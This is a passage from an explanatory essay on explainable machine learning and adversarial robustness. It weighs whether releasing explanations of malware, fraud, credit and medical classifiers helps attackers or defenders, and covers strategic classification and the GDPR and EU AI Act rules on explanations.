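where r₁ to rₘ are the attributions. It equals 1 if they are all the same size and 1/m if only one differs from 0. On the older of two Android datasets, apps with more even attributions were usually harder to disguise. With attributions computed as slope times feature value, and a related measure of evenness, the correlations ranged from 0.47 to 0.80 across five detectors. They were often weaker on the newer dataset, and only 0.18 for one detector.

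Plain gradients were unreliable. A linear detector has the same gradient for every app, so the gradient's evenness can't be used to tell which apps are easier to disguise. For the one nonlinear detector, the relationship was strongly negative on the newer data.

The measure doesn't carry over easily to features with many possible values. When the toy detector's weights become even, its SHAP values change from 6, 2 and 0 to 20, 1.7 and 0. The evenness of the attributions falls from 0.44 to 0.36, although changing a single feature has become less effective. This happens because attributions also depend on how far each feature is from its baseline. In Drebin, every item an app contains has the value 1, so the problem doesn't arise. Melis and colleagues limit their claim to yes-or-no features and attackers who change only a few of them.

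### Robustness and clear explanations

Robust image classifiers often have gradients that make sense to people. Repeatedly adjusting an image's pixels to raise the score for another class usually produces a grainy version of the original if the network is ordinary, but something that looks like the new class if it was adversarially trained. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect in networks made robust by randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and picks the most common label, so adversarial training is not the only cause. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) distinguishes weak, well-matched and excessive robustness, which affect accuracy and the clarity of gradients differently.

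It's tempting to reverse the finding and conclude that clearer explanations make a model robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by training networks to have meaningful gradients without showing them any attacked images. They minimise

J + λ · Σ (1 − cos(∇ₓf_c(x), g(x, c))), summed over the classes c.

The gradient is the direction that raises the score of class c fastest, and g is a direction that should make the image look more like that class. The cosine is 1 when the two directions are the same. The simplest choice of g points from x to a real image of class c or to the average of such images. A more principled choice takes g from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

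The resulting networks resisted PGD much better than ordinary ones. They were about as robust as adversarially trained networks, and more robust when data were scarce. Adding the new term to adversarial training increased robustness by up to 2.24 points, and adding it to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, increased it by up to 5.25 points. These results support the reverse claim, at least for this kind of gradient.

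A calculation with the toy detector suggests why. Suppose the weights instead point along the line from the average program to the program at (6, 0.5, 0), while the two programs' scores stay at −7 and 1. The weights become about 1.32, 0.11 and 0, and the straight-line distance from the program at (6, 0.5, 0) to the boundary rises from 0.154 to 0.75. The original detector had steep slopes in x2 and x3, which hardly differ between the two programs, and those slopes mainly helped the attacker.

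In this example, it matters that the gradient follows a real difference between the classes, which a clear explanation need not do. The original toy detector has the gradient (1, 4, 5) at every input, so its explanation is as simple and stable as possible, yet changing each feature by 0.1 defeats the detector. Conversely, the tiny, steep wiggles considered earlier make the gradient erratic but barely move the boundary. Chen and colleagues' guide maps are also consistent with this, since matching heatmaps to brightness gives a network little information about how the classes differ.

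A heatmap may also look clear because of the explanation method. Ross and Doshi-Velez point out that smoothing methods such as SmoothGrad can hide a network's sensitivity to background pixels, but an attacker can still use the raw gradients.

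## Do explanations help attackers or defenders more?

Hardening a classifier takes time and rarely removes every weak point, so the owner has to decide how much to reveal about it in the meantime. The argument for revealing as little as possible goes like this:

1. Explanations reveal a classifier's weak points.
2. Attackers couldn't find those weak points as cheaply without explanations.
3. Attackers can act on what they learn.
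4. Defenders can't repair the weak points in time.
5. The resulting harm exceeds the benefit to users, auditors and defenders.

Therefore, owners should withhold explanations.

Claims 1 to 4 are about how much harm explanations do, and claim 5 is about how that harm compares with the benefit. Refuting one of the first four therefore lowers the estimated harm but doesn't necessarily show that explanations help defenders more than attackers. For example, if explanations of a spam filter help spammers slightly and nobody else at all, the owner may as well withhold them.

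### Testing the argument

Whether explanations reveal weak points depends on the kind of explanation. The case for withholding counterfactuals seems right, because a counterfactual is already at or past the decision boundary and needs no interpretation. SHAP values can rank weak points in the wrong order, though people who favour withholding can reply that a rough list is enough for an attacker who can test each entry. Their argument is still too broad to cover explanations in general, and Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is uniformly unsafe.

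Attackers can probe a classifier directly, or work out explanations from its answers, even if the owner releases none. Released explanations therefore help them most where each attempt costs money or might alert the defender. Suppose a card thief loses a stolen card, worth €15, every time a fraud filter refuses a payment. Trying 30 possible changes could use up 30 cards, or €450, while an explanation that cuts the list to three limits the cost to €45. Such an explanation would save almost nothing against a malware scanner that attackers can run on their own computers as often as they like.

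A feature that an attacker can't change may still be a weak point, because an attacker with many inputs can select among them instead of altering them. For example, a thief who learns that the filter is less likely to flag older cards can buy older cards. Many features are outside an attacker's control, but this is more of an obstacle when the attacker has only one input to submit. Nobody can make a bank account two years older by next week, and a lender that checks payslips won't accept an invented salary.

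Owners have a head start on repairs because they can compute and study every explanation before releasing any. Some can also react quickly, as Proofpoint says it does with its spam rules. Other classifiers change much more slowly, and retraining can shift a model's reliance from one weak feature to another.

Security engineers often object to secrecy on principle, citing a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed for ciphers in 1883, which says that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The rule is a good reason not to rely on secrecy alone, since secrets leak, but it fits classifiers less well because they have no key. A company can replace a leaked password in a minute, but replacing a decision boundary means retraining, and the new boundary will often run through much the same places because it has to separate the same classes.

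Weighing harm against benefit is the hardest part, because researchers have measured neither well. The only harm that counts is the explanation gain, which most studies don't measure. On the benefit side, *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022) reviews 74 studies. Over 48% of them used explanations to help people such as security analysts make decisions, but researchers tested the explanations on users in only 14% of cases.

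### Publishing methods, informing users and informing auditors

The argument also groups at least three separate choices under "releasing explanations". An organisation can sensibly approve one and reject another.

A new attack, or software that explains any classifier, can't be withdrawn once it is published. But the argument that publishing it makes attacks easier is weak, because anyone can already download SHAP and LIME. Defenders also need published attacks to test their own systems. A paper that names a weak point in a particular product is riskier, because attackers no longer have to find it themselves. Researchers can reduce that risk by telling the product's owner first and publishing once there is a fix.

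An owner might also publish a simplified version of the whole model. Oksuz and colleagues point out that query limits no longer help after that, because anyone can study the simplified model offline.

A classifier's owner who releases explanations to users controls who gets them, what they contain and how often they are released, and can change this policy later. Most attacks that use released explanations against live services depend on this policy.

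Auditors or staff who receive explanations can look for patterns across thousands of decisions and get the model's owner to fix the problems they find. Nadeem and colleagues demonstrate this with a network attack detector, using explanations to find and remove features that the model shouldn't rely on. They also found that readers who don't know how the explanation methods work can easily draw the wrong conclusions.

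Insiders can misuse explanations too. Pachl, Langer and colleagues write in *A View on Vulnerabilites* that most attacks that manipulate explanations assume knowledge of the model's architecture and weights, which developers and malicious insiders are the most likely to have. Withholding explanations from a developer who has the weights protects very little, because the developer can compute the explanations anyway. Controls on who can change the model are more useful.

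Because a company can disguise a biased model's explanations, an auditor should also be able to query the model or inspect it directly.

### A fraud filter, a credit model and a medical classifier

Oksuz and colleagues recommend stating who sends the query, whose data it contains and who the attacker is. These can be the same person or three different people:

| | Fraud filter | Credit model | Medical classifier |
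|---|---|---|---|
| Who triggers the decision | Whoever is paying, possibly a thief | The applicant | A doctor |
| Whose data the model reads | Mainly the cardholder's | The applicant's | The patient's |
| What that first person wants | The payment to go through | The loan | Usually a correct diagnosis |
| What that person can change | The amount, time, shop or card | Some finances, and any unchecked answers | Little, short of tampering with a scan or record |
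| Main risk of an explanation | A thief learns what to avoid | An applicant fakes an answer, or a rival copies the model | Someone steals or manipulates it |

In the fraud case, an explanation on the checkout screen goes to whoever is paying. If that person is a thief, the bank has given them advice on getting past the filter. The bank could instead message the cardholder through its own app. A cardholder whose payment the filter blocked by mistake mainly needs to know that it was blocked and how to confirm it, which doesn't require a list of features. The bank's fraud analysts should get the full explanation.

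A lender shares more interests with its applicants. It wants to approve people who will repay, and many of those people want to know what to change in order to qualify. Their interests conflict when an applicant can raise the score without becoming more likely to repay.

Doctors normally have no reason to fool a diagnostic tool, though a clinic might if an insurer pays only for certain diagnoses. Hiding explanations from doctors would therefore stop few attackers, and it would make the tool harder to check. Most of the danger comes from outsiders. In an example from Pachl and colleagues, an attacker alters a CT scan so that the diagnosis stays the same but the explanation highlights a different region, and a radiologist takes the biopsy from the wrong place. Stolen explanations can also reveal a patient's data, so a hospital should protect them like any other medical record.

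### Gaming a decision and improving one's case

Economists and computer scientists study how people respond to a known decision rule under the name "strategic classification". In the model of Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, an institution announces a classifier first, and each person then decides whether to change their features. In simplified form, a person with features x picks the x′ that maximises

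(value of the decision at x′) − c(x, x′),

where c is the cost of changing x into x′. The institution knows that people will do this and chooses its classifier accordingly.

Suppose a lender looks only at savings, and people repay if they have at least €10,000 of their own. A loan is worth 1 unit to every applicant. Borrowing from a relative for a week to make the account look fuller costs 0.25 units per €1,000, so applicants will add up to €4,000. If the lender announces a threshold of €10,000, everyone with at least €6,000 gets a loan, including many who won't repay. If it announces €14,000 instead, the applicants who reach the threshold are exactly those with at least €10,000 of their own.

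The lender has published its rule and makes no mistakes. But honest applicants with between €10,000 and €14,000 now have to borrow money, at a cost of up to 1 unit each, to get a loan they already deserved. The solution also depends on everyone facing the same borrowing cost. If some applicants can borrow the money for free, no threshold separates the two groups.

Secrecy would avoid these problems if the lender kept its threshold at €10,000 and nobody worked it out or padded their savings. But secrecy can also make the lender's own decisions less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) finds conditions under which this happens when people have to guess a hidden classifier from what happened to others. Suppose the lender secretly uses €14,000, and applicants conclude from their friends' experiences that €12,000 is enough. Nobody with less than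 €14,000 will add enough to qualify, so the lender turns away all the reliable applicants with savings between €10,000 and €14,000.

Borrowing money to inflate savings is gaming because it raises the score without making repayment more likely. Paying off a debt might raise both. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, show that designing a classifier to encourage real improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. Suppose a credit model gives one point for each pet and one for each €1,000 of debt paid off. An applicant who is two points short can make up the difference by paying off €2,000 or by claiming two pets, which is free. The model's scores don't show that only the debt affects repayment, so the lender has to learn that from outside the model.

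Once the lender knows this, removing the pets from the model is better than hiding them from the explanation, since applicants may find out anyway. The lender can then explain the role of debt quite freely, because people who act on the advice become better customers.

This reasoning applies much less to a fraud filter or a malware detector. A card thief has no legitimate way to get a purchase approved, so nearly every change a thief makes in response to an explanation is gaming. The exception is a wrongly blocked customer, who might, for example, tell the bank before their next trip abroad.

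### What researchers recommend

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that institutions exaggerate the danger of gaming. They would ask how closely a feature is tied to what the institution really cares about, how easily people can change it, and whether such changes would lead to wrong decisions. They think disclosure causes harmful gaming only in a narrow range of cases. Wachter and colleagues also favour giving counterfactual explanations to the people affected, as does the European consumer organisation BEUC. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC says that people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions about credit, insurance or jobs without knowing the reasons.

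De Laat (2018), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, is more restrictive. He recommends full transparency for oversight bodies but normally not for the public, because of the risks of gaming, lost privacy and harm to companies' competitive position. The two camps disagree less than it first appears, because he is discussing access to the data and algorithms, which is much more than an explanation of one decision, and he also wants algorithmic decisions to become more understandable.

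Oksuz and colleagues want owners to choose each protection based on what it protects and how an attacker would get the explanation. They don't take a general position for or against disclosure. Their advice is sensible, but it requires owners to know what their explanations reveal, and few studies isolate that.

Cofone and Strandburg's questions seem the most useful for deciding particular cases. Applying them supports telling applicants about verified income, but often supports restricting explanations of a fraud filter, because thieves can easily change the amount, time or card and so cause a wrong decision.

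### Explanations under the GDPR

European law limits a company's freedom to choose how much it explains. When a computer alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good. Dun & Bradstreet said that trade secrecy protected it from having to tell her more.

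An expert in the Vienna proceedings thought that CK should get the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the intervals within which values stayed the same. The Court of Justice instead required the company to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied. A complex formula alone doesn't meet this standard, and neither does a detailed account of every step. The company must give this explanation even if its system is complex.

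Under the judgment, the Vienna court could also decide that it is enough to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, the type that most directly reveals the decision boundary.

The Court of Justice ruled that if a company thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled against an Austrian provision that generally excluded access when it would reveal a trade secret.

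This procedure resembles de Laat's recommendation, except that the person can still receive part of the information. But it can be slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the firm had infringed CK's right to an explanation, and she was still trying to enforce that decision when the EU judgment came in February 2025.

### The AI Act after the 2026 postponement

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and Annex I covers regulated products, such as medical devices.

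Article 13 requires the organisation that supplies a system (the provider) to make it transparent enough for the organisations that use it (the deployers) to interpret its output. The instructions must include any known circumstances that may affect the system's accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. The provider therefore has to tell a deployer such as a bank or hospital about these weak points, but Article 13 doesn't require it to tell the public.

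Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article also covers accidental errors and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes between these adversarial and non-adversarial kinds of robustness. Explanations can help staff find accidental faults, even where they might also help an attacker.

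Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on the output of most Annex III systems significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right, this one can apply when a loan officer makes the final decision. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and EU or national law can make exceptions.

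In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the Act's duties, because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The position in December 2026 is:

| Provision | Who receives what | Does it apply now? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The affected person gets the logic behind an automated decision | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer gets instructions and known limitations | No. From 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
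| AI Act, Article 15 | Nobody receives an explanation, since the duty concerns accuracy and security | No. Same dates as Article 13 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person gets the system's role and the decision's main elements | Formally since 2 August 2026, but its practical effect is unclear |

The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, and the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that duties the amendments don't address keep their original dates. But Article 86 refers to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Read literally, the amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already in use by then from most of the Act unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For now, a refused loan applicant has a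 much safer claim under the GDPR.

The rule on significant changes could also slow repairs. Under Regulation 2026/1744, such a change should trigger full compliance, including a conformity assessment, so a provider may hesitate to harden an old classifier if that requires a significant redesign.

The three example systems fall under different rules. Annex III's entry on creditworthiness covers credit models but exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, so the three articles usually won't apply to a payment filter. The GDPR may still apply if the filter's decisions affect people seriously enough. A diagnostic tool that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device falls under Annex I, so it is subject to Articles 13 and 15 but not Article 86.

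### Whether the laws conflict

The EU's rules on disclosing how classifiers work don't strictly conflict with its rules on protecting them from people who would exploit that knowledge, because a company can comply with both. Under Article 13, the most sensitive information goes to deployers. Article 86 requires an explanation of only the main elements of a decision, and the Court of Justice doesn't require disclosure of the full algorithm. Article 15 requires security measures that suit the risks, which could include limits on what the company releases beyond its legal duties.

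There is still some practical tension over how much detail to give. Suppose the toy detector were a credit model, and the lender told an applicant with values (6, 0.5, 0) how much each feature would have to change, by itself, to alter the decision. The answers would be reductions of 1, 0.25 and 0.2. These are inversely proportional to the weights 1, 4 and 5, and each gives a point on the boundary, so one complete answer would reveal the whole boundary of a linear model. An answer about a single feature, such as "a reduction of 0.25 in x2 would have been enough", reveals one point on it and may still tell the applicant what they need.

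A bank might argue that any useful explanation would help fraudsters. Its detection rules could qualify as a trade secret if they are secret, if their secrecy gives them commercial value, and if the bank has taken reasonable steps to protect them. National law can also restrict GDPR rights, within limits, to prevent crime. But where the right to an explanation applies, a bank that relies on trade secrecy has to show the disputed material to the authority or the court rather than simply refuse.
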